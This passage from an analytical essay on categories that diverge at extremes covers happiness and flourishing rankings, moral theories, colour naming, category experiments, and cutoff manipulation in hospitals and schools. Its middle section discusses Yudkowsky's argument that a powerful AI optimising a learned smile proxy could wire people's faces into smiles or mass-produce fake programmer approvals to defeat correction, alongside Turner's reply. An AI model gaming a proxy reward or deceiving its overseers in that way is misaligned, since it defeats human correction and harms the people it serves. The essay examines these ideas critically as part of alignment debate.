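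The broader pattern he described still holds. Nordic countries take five of the top six places for life ratings, while six of the top ten for positive emotions are in Latin America. Helliwell and colleagues find that, after allowing for factors such as social support and freedom, richer countries have higher life ratings but not more positive emotion. For its own index of positive experiences, the polling company Gallup asks people whether they felt well rested, were treated with respect, smiled or laughed, enjoyed themselves, and learned or did something interesting the day before. Spectrum News 13's *Global feelings of positivity return to prepandemic levels, Gallup says* (2024) lists the leaders for 2023 as Paraguay and Panama, followed by Guatemala, Mexico and Indonesia.

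The order of countries changes again when the measure includes meaning. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people in 22 countries and averaged their answers about happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships.

| Country | Life rating, 2023–2025 (rank among 147) | Gallup's positive experiences, 2023 | Flourishing without finances (rank among 22) |
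|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5 | outside the top five | 18 |
| Mexico | 12 | top five | 2 |
| Paraguay | 57 | top five | not surveyed |
| Japan | 61 | outside the top five | 22 |
| Indonesia | 87 | top five | 1 |

An index that combines many questions doesn't settle which country is happiest, because its makers have to choose the questions. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* used data from 2009 to 2019 and a different set of items for the same five areas. Indonesia again ranked far higher than it did on life ratings, 10th instead of 89th, but the top three were New Zealand, Ireland and Australia.

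*Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) compared 132 nations and found that life satisfaction was substantially higher in rich nations, while meaning was higher in poor ones, partly because people there were more religious. This supports Alexander's claim that the choice of measure changes the ranking, but it creates a problem for his explanation. He argues that two positively correlated measures can diverge at their extremes, but satisfaction and meaning move in opposite directions as nations get richer.

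### Does a meaningful life feel worse?

Alexey Guzey, in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, makes a stronger objection. He claims that positive emotion and meaning are "perfectly negatively correlated", so that for each unit of meaning gained, a unit of positive emotion is lost. He thinks the most meaningful life is a constant struggle against adversity for an important goal. As evidence, he cites a start-up's chief executive, who describes almost unbearable stress in work that also gives him great energy, and Vietnam veterans who both hated and loved the war.

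Guzey then undermines his own claim. He adds more imagined lives to the diagram until the trade-off disappears, and concludes that nobody can examine every way of living, so writers pick the points that suit their story. In a survey of a representative sample, the writer at least doesn't pick the points.

In *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, Zambelli, Tse and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from the 202,898 people in the Global Flourishing Study. How happy people usually feel correlated at 0.43 with understanding their purpose in life and at 0.58 with finding what they do worthwhile. Even people who said they could always give up some happiness now for more later tended to be slightly happier than others, with a correlation of 0.29. When the researchers compared each pair of answers while holding the other ten fixed, they found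 no statistically significant negative link in any country.

These figures refute a perfect negative correlation across people, but an individual may still face the trade-off that Guzey describes. Suppose Ann scores 8 out of 10 on both meaning and positive emotion, while Bob scores 4 on both. Each could take a harder job that adds a point of meaning and removes a point of positive emotion. Whichever jobs they chose, Ann would still have more meaning than Bob and be happier, perhaps because her health and friendships raise both her scores. The direction of the relationship can also depend on whether we compare people or countries. Psychologie Aktuell's *Residents of poorer nations find greater meaning in life*, which carries a press release on the 132-nation study, quotes Oishi as saying that Americans who are more satisfied with life also find more meaning in it.

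The modest size of the positive correlations may weaken Alexander's argument more than Guzey's anecdotes do. Suppose one person uses "happiness" to mean only good feelings and another uses it to mean only a sense of purpose. If both quantities are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.43, the two people will agree on which of two randomly chosen lives is happier only 64% of the time, so they should soon notice that they disagree. For them to agree 99.9% of the time, the two quantities would need a correlation of about 0.999995.

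But people probably mix the ingredients, and they seldom argue about random pairs. If one person gives feelings twice the weight of purpose and another does the reverse, their scores correlate at 0.92 and they agree on 87% of random pairs. The second person will disagree with the first on only about one in 1,600 pairs of lives that the first puts two standard deviations apart, like the millionaire and the prisoner, but on 44% of pairs that the first puts a tenth of a standard deviation apart.

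Disagreement therefore depends on how close two cases are as well as how extreme they are. In the life ratings, adjacent countries in the top 20 are about 0.05 points apart on average, while adjacent countries among the 107 in the middle are about 0.02 apart. Two people with different concepts would probably disagree about the order of adjacent countries at least as often in the middle as at the top, though they have less reason to argue over which country comes 70th.

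None of this affects Alexander's account of how a child learns the word "happiness". His examples leave the word's meaning open regardless of whether the ingredients of happiness correlate positively, negatively or not at all.

### Moral theories and railway lines

Alexander's main subject is morality, which he thinks people also learn from everyday cases. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much wellbeing they produce, agree with religious believers that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Their theories diverge when taken to extremes. Alexander says that utilitarianism would then mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality would mean people spending all their time singing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. These are caricatures, and a utilitarian who values more than pleasure would reject the rats, but the example works as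 long as the two theories recommend the same ordinary acts and different extreme ones.

Alexander admits that his metaphor may not fit this case. People with a very strong grip still have fairly strong arms, but a universe of drugged rats is an abomination to a religious believer, not the second-best outcome. He instead compares the theories to the trains of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, passengers can take any line because they all follow the same route. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

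The difference matters when choosing between theories. If two normally distributed measures have a correlation of 0.9, selecting by one still gets 90% of the possible gain on the other. In the railway example, two lines can match perfectly along the shared stretch and then separate completely, and no amount of data from that stretch would show where. This is the extremal mechanism, as in the example of the scout who had measured only men below 210 cm.

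Alexander finds the same split within himself. He writes that, by his own moral sense, he should follow the Red Line and the Green Line together. Once they separate, he has to end up far from one of them, and either destination will feel wrong. For example, utilitarianism leads to acceptable choices as long as creating and destroying people is difficult. If it became easy, some utilitarians would want to create as many people as possible and others would want to create none, and he finds both awful.

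He thinks this is a problem only for people who, like him, believe that morality depends on human conceptions of it, because anyone who believes in moral facts can do what is actually right. But people who believe in moral facts still have to find out what is right, and if their evidence consists of intuitions about everyday cases, they face the same uncertainty.

Some of Alexander's readers concluded that people should stay where most moral theories agree. Another reader thought this was good advice for almost everyone alive, but less helpful to someone with the power to reshape the world. Guzey also objected that some moral codes can't be plotted on a scale, because they treat certain sins as worse than any number of others, or give no moral value to acts such as a walk in the woods. He later decided these were bad arguments.

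### Smiles, tanks and concepts that fit the data

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make intelligent machines love people. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recognition into more powerful machines as their basic values, rewarding the machines when people were happy and punishing them when people were not. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny pictures of smiles would not fool it.

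In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that Hibbard underestimated how hard it is to convey a category by example. He begins with the number of concepts that fit any set of labels. If images have only three pixels, each black or white, there are eight possible images and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into "smile" and "not a smile". Once someone has labelled five of the images, eight ways of sorting the other three still fit. Each unlabelled image counts as a smile in four of those eight.

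Yudkowsky uses black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 such images, a number with nearly 20,000 digits, and the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to that number. Each labelled image halves the number of concepts that still fit, but an enormous number remain after any realistic number of images. What a machine learns therefore depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some fitting concepts over others.

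The labels can't show whether this tendency matches what people want. Suppose the training photos include smiles, frowns, cats, boats and cars. One concept that fits the labels counts a molecular smiley face as a smile, and another does not. Hibbard finds the right answer obvious, but Yudkowsky says this is because Hibbard knows what he wants the machine to do. Someone with a different purpose, such as classifying artworks, might say that the painted Mona Lisa is smiling.

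New technology can also raise questions that nobody considered when labelling the examples. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long dispute. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't learn from them whether switching off her life support was murder. No one then was on life support, so the considerations that divide people over her case played no part in labelling the pictures.

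The last step of the argument is that a machine's behavior may change as it becomes more powerful. A weak machine can earn its reward only by pleasing the people around it, so it produces familiar cases and appears to work. A much more powerful machine can make things that never appeared in the training photos, and it will look for whatever scores highest. If its concept differs from the intended one for anything it can make, that difference may determine what it makes.

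Yudkowsky illustrates the gap between training and use with an unverified story about the US Army. Researchers took 100 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks, and trained a neural network on half of them. It classified the other half perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The photos held back for testing had the same flaw, so they didn't reveal the problem. Yudkowsky had heard several versions of the story, never found an original source and said that it "might or might not be fact".

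Yudkowsky ends with a different objection, which would apply even if the machine learned exactly what counts as a human smile. A superintelligence could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and copy them. The machine would be right about every smile, and the failure would come from using smiles as a proxy for happiness. Hibbard had changed his proposal in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "yes, that's happiness".

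### Turner's reply

About sixteen years after the essay, the AI researcher Alex Turner replied that the supposedly hard case had turned out to be easy. He asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces, and it gave the answer people would give. Turner concluded that arguments from the number of possible concepts were wrong or at least irrelevant, because Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive bias.

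He is right that the count predicts very little. It treats all the fitting concepts alike, although no useful learner does. With three pixels, a machine biased toward simple rules might choose "mostly black" over the other seven concepts that fit, which might be exactly what the labeller meant. Yudkowsky himself wrote that supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias. The count shows that something besides the labels must determine which concept the machine learns, but not that the result will be bad.

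In the same essay, Yudkowsky mocked the idea of building a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games, but strong chess programs now rely on neural networks. His defenders point out that these programs also search through possible moves or learn by playing against themselves.

Other readers objected that Turner's test couldn't show what a model would do with more power. Developers train language models to give answers that people rate highly, they argued, so a capable model would condemn the smiley faces either way. Turner's supporters answered that a model can't predict what people will approve of without learning roughly where they draw the line. This is a fair reply to the 2008 essay, which describes the "real problem" as one of communicating category boundaries. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say his worry was always that a machine would understand human values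 without caring about them. His passage about wiring people's faces into smiles fits that reading, but much of the essay is about whether examples can convey a concept.

Turner's evidence is still limited to one answer to one question. People had discussed molecular smiley faces online for years, so the expected answer may have been in the model's training data. His test also used a case that someone had already thought of and described. Hibbard's proposal would have a powerful machine search for whatever the recogniser scores highest, which could be something nobody had thought to ask about.

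### The most face-like face

The AI researcher Katja Grace pointed out that machines learn to produce realistic human faces without leaving out important features such as the nose. She suggested that if machines can learn something as intricate as a face, they might also learn human values well enough. A critic replied that such a system would probably produce something strange if asked for the most face-like thing possible.

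The critic's request can mean two different things. One is to set the random numbers that an image generator turns into pictures to their most probable value, zero. One commenter pointed out that this gives a perfectly normal face. The other is to search for the picture that gets the highest score from a classifier, which takes a picture and returns a score. Success at the first is weak evidence about the second.

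A calculation with a single feature shows why. Suppose the contrast between eyes and skin averages 6 in faces and 2 in other pictures, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group and a normal distribution. If the two groups are equally common, the best possible classifier scores a picture with contrast x by the logarithm of the odds that it is a face:

score = (x − 2)²/2 − (x − 6)²/2 = 4x − 16

This classifier calls a picture a face when its contrast is above 4, and it is right about 98% of the time on the pictures it was built for. A generator that samples faces will mostly produce contrasts between 4 and 8. An average face scores 8, which means odds of about 3,000 to 1 that it is a face. But the score keeps rising with contrast, even as pictures become less like real faces. A picture with a contrast of 20 scores 64, though it is 14 standard deviations from the average face and resembles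 nothing in either group. Researchers have produced strange, high-scoring images like this by optimising pictures against real classifiers.

Some image generators combine the two operations by searching for pictures that are both probable and high-scoring. In the example, one could add w times the classifier's score to the logarithm of a picture's probability among faces. The sum is highest at a contrast of 6 + 4w, which is 7 when w is 0.25, still an ordinary face, and 18 when w is 3. The method works as long as w is small enough to keep the result near real faces, much as a penalty on drift can keep a language model near its starting policy.

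One person in this exchange argued that a planning machine could work like an image generator, sampling from realistic plans that lead to good outcomes, and would never need to maximise a score. Another replied that someone who wants a superb essay doesn't want the most typical one, so the machine has to judge quality reliably far from ordinary examples. The example of faces can't resolve this disagreement, because most people want only an ordinary face from a face generator, while someone who asks a machine to cure a disease wants a result that nobody has produced before.

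## Laboratory experiments on how people use categories

Psychologists and linguists have studied how real people use words to sort things, whereas Alexander and Yudkowsky argue mostly from imagined cases, such as a child who learns "happiness" from a millionaire and a prisoner. Researchers often study colour because everyone can look at the same samples. Other experimenters attach labels to something graded, such as the length of a line, and test whether the labels lead people to misjudge it.

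### Colour names in 110 languages

For the World Color Survey, about 2,640 speakers of 110 unwritten languages named 330 coloured chips. They saw the chips one at a time in a fixed random order, according to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) used the survey and data from English to test whether languages divide up colours efficiently.

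In the model, a speaker has a colour in mind and a listener hears only a word. The *complexity* of a vocabulary is the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's idea of the colour. Its *accuracy* is the number of bits the word carries about the colour itself. The two can differ because the speaker's idea is blurred.

Suppose there are only four shades, two similar blues and two similar reds, and people mention each equally often. A speaker with one of the blues in mind gives that blue a 60% chance and the other blue a 40% chance. The same goes for the reds.

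| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| "Blue" and "red" | 1 | 1 |
| Two words, each for one blue and one red | 1 | 0.03 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.03 |

Zaslavsky and colleagues score a vocabulary by its complexity minus β times its accuracy, where β is the weight on accuracy and a lower score is better. The best possible vocabularies for all values of β form a limit that no language can exceed. A vocabulary of four color words is twice as complex as one with only "blue" and "red", but it tells the listener almost nothing more if the speaker is unsure which blue it was.

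For each language, the researchers found the β at which it came closest to the limit. The average β was 1.03, so accuracy counted only slightly more than simplicity. With that weight, the two words "blue" and "red" score −0.03 in the example, while one word scores 0 and four words score 0.94.

Real languages fell short of the limit by an average of 0.18. Most sensible vocabularies might come that close, so the researchers compared each language with 39 altered versions of it, made by shifting all its words the same distance around the circle of hues. In 93% of languages, the real vocabulary did better than all 39 altered versions, and in the rest it did better than most of them. If the position of the words made no difference, a real language would beat all 39 only one time in 40.

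The calculation also depends on how often people need to mention each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this from the naming data and tested the estimate on languages they had left out. When they instead assumed that people mention all colours equally often, the average shortfall rose only to 0.24, but the mismatch between real vocabularies and the predicted ones rose from 0.18 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 means identical. The evidence that languages are efficient is therefore stronger than the evidence that the theory predicts their particular words.

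They also assumed that speakers of every language have the same communicative needs, though they acknowledged that cultures may differ. According to a related paper, *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), these needs affect color naming as well as eyesight does.

The theory fits less well for the simplest vocabularies. As β rises, the efficient vocabularies gain words roughly in the order that Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969 for the evolution of real languages. But the theory predicts that yellow appears first, while the simplest languages in the survey have main categories for black, white and red and no dominant one for yellow.

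The theory also predicts soft boundaries, where the same speaker sometimes calls a chip "green" and sometimes "blue". The survey data fit this prediction, but the researchers averaged the speakers of each language. If 12 of 24 speakers always call a chip green and the other 12 always call it blue, the average is the same as if all 24 used each word half the time. This matters because *The color communication game* reports considerable differences in colour vocabulary among speakers of the same language.

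Researchers disagree about how vocabularies become efficient. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, consider whether languages share certain features because they help people communicate efficiently or because they make words easier to learn. Learners might, for example, prefer *convex* colour categories, in which any colour between two members is also a member. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, discuss the argument that learners favour only simple vocabularies, so the pressure to make vocabularies informative must come from people using the words.

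Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, found that neural networks developed efficient, human-like colour words when they learned vocabularies from one another over generations and also used them to communicate. Learning alone, communication alone and a preference for convex categories gave less clear results. However, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, got efficient vocabularies from networks that only played a colour-discrimination game. They conclude that efficiency comes from having to communicate in separate symbols, not from human biology. Simulations like these can show that a process can produce efficient words, but not that it produced the ones people use.

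Colour is also a favourable case for the view that words follow clusters. Someone who asks for the blue cup wants the listener to pick the right one, and neither gains from stretching the word "blue". The model of colour naming assumes this shared interest, which the teacher and employer in Crawford and Sobel's model lack.

### Birds, furniture and language models

People's categories look much less efficient in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses data from three 1970s studies in which people rated how well items fitted a category. They rated a robin as a typical bird, for example, and a bat as a poor one. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

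Shani and colleagues compared these categories with groupings derived from more than 40 language models. A language model represents each word as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that works like a position in space. The researchers grouped the items by their embeddings using *k-means*, which assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats.

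The models' groups matched the human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.45 using their input embeddings and about 0.55 at their best internal layer. The second figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose each model's layer by its agreement with people. BERT-large, a small older model, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size.

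The models did worse at distinguishing good examples of a category from poor ones. Shani and colleagues measured how close the embedding of each item, such as "robin", was to that of its category, "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how good an example the item was. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models trained to predict the next word. This test is indirect, because a model might still give human-like ratings if asked.

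Their main claim is that the models' groups balance compression and detail better than people's categories do. They measure the balance with this sum, in which a lower score is better:

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity here is the number of bits a category gives about which item someone has in mind. Distortion is the expected squared error, which again depends on how distance is measured. The researchers set β to 1, and k-means groups scored lower than human categories at every number of groups they tried.

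This result is close to guaranteed. The 1970s ratings don't give the items positions in space, so the distances have to come from a model's embeddings. K-means forms its clusters by reducing squared distance in those embeddings, which is exactly what the distortion term measures, whereas the human categories were not formed that way.

In O'Connor's example of edible roots, the categories "cook it" and "eat it raw" have an L of 6.25 when distance is measured by shade. The categories "pale" and "dark" lower L to 2.25, even though they lead to the wrong action half the time.

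The study also doesn't contradict the findings on colour, because the two used different measures. Zaslavsky and colleagues evaluated colour words by how similar colours look to people, while Shani and colleagues evaluated human categories by distances between a model's embeddings. A fairer comparison might group items using one model's embeddings and score both those groups and the human categories using another's. Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept inefficient categories in exchange for flexible reasoning, but they didn't test whether the categories help people reason.

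### Lines marked A and B

The typicality ratings show that people notice differences within a category. Psychologists have also looked for cases where a label hides those differences or exaggerates differences between categories.

In *Classification and quantitative judgement*, Tajfel and Wilkes (1963) asked people to judge the lengths of eight vertical lines, graded from short to long (described in Foroni and Rothbart, 2011). In one condition, the four shorter lines had one label, such as A, and the four longer lines had another, such as B. People who saw these labels judged the two groups to be further apart in length than people who saw no labels did. Labels unrelated to length had no such effect. There was also some evidence that people judged lines within a group to be more alike as they gained experience with the labels. Psychologists call this pattern *accentuation*.

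Accentuation can come from sensible guessing, so these people did not necessarily mistake the label for the length. Suppose the lines measure 16, 17 and so on up to 23 cm, and a viewer's impression of each has a random error with a variance of 1.25, the same as the variance of the lengths within each group. The best simple guess is then halfway between the viewer's impression and the group's average, which is 17.5 cm for A and 21.5 cm for B.

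With labels, the viewer will on average put the 19 cm line at 18.25 cm and the 20 cm line at 20.75 cm, so a gap of 1 cm becomes 2.5 cm. Without labels, the best guess moves slightly towards the overall average of 19.5 cm, and the gap shrinks to about 0.8 cm. Although the viewer exaggerates the difference at the boundary when given labels, they judge length better overall, with an expected squared error of 0.63 compared with 1.01 without labels.

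If people use labels to help them estimate length, they should rely on labels more when they are less sure of the length. *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation* reports a replication in which Belgian and American participants estimated lines in centimetres or inches. Accentuation appeared again and was stronger when participants used the less familiar unit (inches for Belgians, centimetres for Americans). The paper suggests that familiar units may explain why other researchers had trouble replicating the effect. Drače and Čehajić (2021), in *Emotional Determinants of Categorical Accentuation*, also found accentuation, most strongly in people who had watched a horror film before judging the lines.

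Category learning doesn't always produce this effect. Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998), in *Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning*, taught people new categories and found no such effect when the items, such as lines, varied in only one dimension. With more complex items, people came to see members of the same category as more alike but didn't see members of different categories as more different.

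### Reasoning from the likeliest category

The letters on the lines were always right, but in real life people often have to guess a category before they can use it, and they may then forget that it was a guess. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross studied this in *Predictions From Uncertain Categorizations* (1994), using sets of geometric shapes supposedly drawn by different children.

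Suppose someone finds a square that has a 60% chance of being Peter's drawing and a 40% chance of being Chris's. Half of each child's drawings are red, whatever their shape, so the square has a 50% chance of being red. That chance would fall to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% if Chris never used red, and rise to 0.3 + 0.4 = 70% if he used only red. Someone who assumes that Peter drew the square will say 50% in all three cases.

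Most people in the 1994 experiments behaved roughly like this. Murphy, Chen and Ross (2012) reported in *Reasoning with uncertain categories* that changing the less likely category generally didn't change people's predictions. In *Category-based predictions*, Ross and Murphy used stories in which an object might belong to either of two categories. People relied on just one, even when the researchers emphasised the uncertainty.

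However, an unchanged average can hide a minority who reason differently. Murphy and colleagues ran five experiments with simple artificial categories and found that most people focused on the most likely one, but a group consistently used all the relevant categories. Murphy and Ross, in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, introduced a method that classifies individual answers instead of relying on the absence of an average effect. They found that people combine categories under some conditions. People are also more likely to do this when they are asked for the probability of each category and their answers stay on the screen, which suggests that they can weigh both possibilities but usually don't think to.

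The error from ignoring the second category grows with uncertainty about the first. If the probability that Peter drew the square were 95%, assuming that he did would put the estimate off by at most 2.5 percentage points, instead of 20. The error is therefore largest near a boundary, where a case could easily belong to either category.

### Counting the evidence on each side

People can also impose categories on uncategorised numbers. In *The Binary Bias*, Fisher and Keil (2018) ran six studies with 1,851 participants in total. When people combined conflicting scientific reports, they paid attention to which side each report favoured but gave the wrong weight to how strongly it did so. They did the same with common kinds of charts, and this affected their decisions about health, money and public policy.

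Fisher and Keil explain these judgements with an *imbalance score*, which compares the number of data points on each side of a midpoint. *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, from the Association for Psychological Science, notes that people may infer the midpoint if nobody states it.

Suppose two restaurants each have five reviews, on a scale where 3 is neutral. One has scores of 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2, which average 3.2. The other has 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, which average 2.8. Someone who only counts good and bad reviews will prefer the second restaurant, because it has three good reviews and the first has two, even though the second has a lower average.

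Counting how many reports fall on each side of the midpoint can be a reasonable way to weigh evidence. If the reports are normally distributed around the truth, and the truth is close to the midpoint, counting uses about 64% of the information that averaging does, so ten counted reports are about as informative as six averaged ones. A median split keeps the same share for the same reason.

With the heavy-tailed t-distribution described earlier (three degrees of freedom), counting ten reports is about as informative as averaging 16, because a single extreme result can't dominate the count. People who often meet exaggerated claims may therefore have good reason to count. But someone who has to give the average of five visible numbers doesn't need this protection, and counting will make the answer worse.

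### Labels that nobody wants to change

A wrong guess about a line or a child's drawing matters little to the participant, and the categories usually mean nothing outside the experiment. If more were at stake, people might look harder at the line or remember that Chris could have drawn the square. They might instead hold more firmly to a familiar category, and low-stakes experiments can't show which would happen.

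The participants also had little to gain from changing a label, so we can learn little about gaming from the experiments, but they do suggest why somemight try it. In the example with the lines, the viewer's average guess for the 19 cm line rises from 18.25 cm to 20.25 cm if someone secretly changes its label from A to B. The guess for any other A line would also rise by 2 cm, but the viewer is least likely to notice the change on this one because it looks most like a B.

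A viewer who knew about the cheating could rely less on the labels. Suppose one in ten lines marked B were an A line chosen at random. The best simple guess for a line marked B would then give the group's average a weight of about 32%, down from 50%. The viewer would rely less on correct labels as well as false ones, and would judge length less accurately. Doctors and teachers sometimes have a reason to move a case across a cutoff, and the people who read their labels may not know how often this happens.

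## Field studies of cutoffs and targets in hospitals and schools

Hospitals and schools record which side of a cutoff each case fell on, so researchers can study labels with real consequences without running an experiment. Researchers use two main designs. One compares cases just above and just below the cutoff to find out how the label affects people. The other counts the cases on each side to find out whether somebody has moved cases across the cutoff.

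*Antenatal corticosteroid administration and early school age child development*, a study from British Columbia, uses the first design, which statisticians call *regression discontinuity*. Doctors give steroids to women who are likely to deliver early, because the drugs protect newborns' breathing, and guidelines recommend them only before 34 weeks of pregnancy. A baby's health doesn't change abruptly at 34 weeks, so babies just on either side of the cutoff should differ only in how likely their mothers were to have received the drugs. If the rate of breathing trouble jumps at 34 weeks, the guideline is the likely reason. The design comes close to random assignment, but only for cases near the cutoff, so it can't show what steroids do at 28 weeks.

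This design works only if people act on the label. American advice on weight gain in pregnancy changes sharply at certain values of body mass index. At 30, the cutoff for obesity, the middle of the recommended range drops by 2.25 kg. *The impact of IOM recommendations on gestational weight gain among US women* found that women's weight gain dropped there by only about 0.2 kg, and that the drop at 25, the cutoff for overweight, was too small to distinguish from zero. Comparing women on either side of these cutoffs would therefore reveal little about the effects of gaining less weight.

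A label can also have little effect on what people do next. *The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) compared students just either side of a university pass mark. Their dropout rates within two years differed by less than half a percentage point, a difference within the margin of error. Because markers might have raised some grades to a pass, the researchers repeated the analysis without the students closest to the pass mark. The estimate and the number of students were exactly the same, so the exclusion seems to have removed nobody, and the check provides little evidence about whether such changes affected the result.

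The second design looks for that kind of nudging directly. Without interference, the number of cases should change gradually from one value to the next. Barreca, Lindo and Waddell (2011), in *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs*, write that manipulation usually leaves too few cases at several values on the unfavourable side and too many at several values on the favourable side. This pile-up is interesting in itself, but it undermines the first design because the cases that somebody moved probably differ from those left behind.

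### Newborns at 1,500 grams

Hospitals classify babies born weighing less than 1,500 grams as very low birth weight, and many use the label to decide how intensively to treat them. *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (Almond, Doyle and colleagues, 2010) compared American babies born between 1983 and 2002 who weighed just under or just over 1,500 grams. Although lighter babies generally die more often, those just under the cutoff were about one percentage point less likely to die within a year than those just over it, 5.5% of whom died.

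Hospital records from five states showed that the lighter babies also received more care. Their treatment cost about $4,000 more than the $40,000 average for babies just above the line. Almond and colleagues estimate that saving a life near the cutoff cost around $550,000, if the extra spending reflects all the additional help babies received because of the label. That would suggest that hospitals had drawn the line too low, since babies of 1,510 grams could presumably have benefited from the same care.

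Studies elsewhere found benefits that lasted into school. *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement* reports that children in Chile and Norway who got extra care because of the cutoff had lower mortality and did 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations better at school. Chyn, Gold and Hastings found a larger gain in Rhode Island, where babies just under 1,500 grams later scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on tests and were 17 percentage points more likely to enrol in college.

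### Rounded weights

The comparison at 1,500 grams assumes that babies on the two sides are alike. In *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs*, Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010) found a reason other than cheating to doubt this. Some hospitals weighed babies to the nearest gram, while others rounded to the nearest ounce or 100 grams. Babies with rounded weights were less healthy. They were also more likely to have poor, less educated mothers, perhaps because hospitals with less money bought cheaper scales. Some of these babies were recorded at exactly 1,500 grams, and a larger group at 1,503 grams (53 ounces). Both weights are just on the heavy side of the cutoff, so these babies raise the death rate there.

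Barreca, Lindo and Waddell use free school lunches to show how rounding can make a program appear to have an effect when it has none. In their example, families with incomes at or below a cutoff get free lunches, which make no difference to attendance. Four-fifths of families report their exact income, and their children are never absent. The rest report a round number, and their children miss half a day a week. In their simulation, one of the round numbers is the cutoff itself. Very close to the cutoff, about 70% of eligible families are then rounders, so eligible children miss an average of 0.35 days a week, while ineligible children miss none. Free lunches appear to cause absence, and the apparent effect grows when the analysis is limited to incomes nearer the cutoff. The usual checks for manipulation often miss this because they test for a shift in the counts, not a single spike.

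To test for the problem among newborns, Barreca and colleagues estimated how weighing less than each multiple of 100 grams from 1,000 to 3,000 "affected" four measures of mortality. Most of these 21 cutoffs have no medical significance, yet with a narrow comparison window, all 84 estimates showed lower mortality below the cutoff. When the researchers dropped every weight recorded at a multiple of 100 grams or of an ounce, the estimates scattered around zero, including those at 1,500 grams.

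Barreca, Guldi and colleagues first concluded, in a working paper, that the very-low-birth-weight label had no impact on mortality. In the published version, *Saving Babies?* (2011), they claimed only that the original finding of a benefit is highly sensitive to the babies closest to the line, which weakens confidence in it. Almond, Doyle and colleagues replied in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (2011) that the benefit shrinks without those babies but remains large. They found it concentrated in what they call low-quality hospitals, where leaving those babies out made little difference to the estimate.

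Leaving out babies near the cutoff can also bias the comparison. Bartalotti, Brummet and Dieterle (2019), in *A Correction for Regression Discontinuity Designs with Group-Specific Mismeasurement*, point out that excluding weights from 1,497 to 1,503 grams removes about a fifth of the babies above the cutoff and hardly any below it. Most of the remaining babies have weights recorded in ounces, so the comparison is between babies who differ by 29 to 85 grams. The heavier ones would survive more often anyway, which could hide a benefit to the lighter ones.

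Bartalotti and colleagues instead keep the babies and correct for the rounding. A recorded weight of 1,500 grams could mean anything from 1,450 to 1,549, so some of these babies missed the label, and the care, because of a coarse scale. After the correction, they estimate that the label lowers mortality by 0.67 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.13 to 1.21. Leaving out the babies at exactly 1,500 grams no longer changes the result. Leaving out all babies from 1,497 to 1,503 grams reverses its sign, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish a benefit from a harm. The correction assumes that every weight at a round number was rounded, and it can't account for other differences between hospitals with good and bad scales.

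Most of this evidence fits a benefit somewhat smaller than the original estimate, though the American death records alone can't establish it. A study of a different cutoff gives some reassurance that such studies don't always find a benefit. *The Long-Term Effects of Income for At-Risk Infants* (Hawkins, Hollrah and colleagues, 2025) examined cash payments to low-income American families whose babies weighed less than 1,200 grams. The payments were worth 27% of family income for the first years, yet the researchers detected no improvement in the children's health. Rounding, if it had any influence, would probably have made the payments look helpful.

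### New York's exam markers

Pupils in New York must pass the Regents exams to finish high school, and for years teachers marked the papers of pupils at their own school. Unlike a coarse scale, which rounds every baby's weight regardless of the consequences, these teachers knew what a score would mean for the pupil. A score of 65 out of 100 in each of five core subjects earned a Regents Diploma, and older cohorts could get a lesser diploma with 55.

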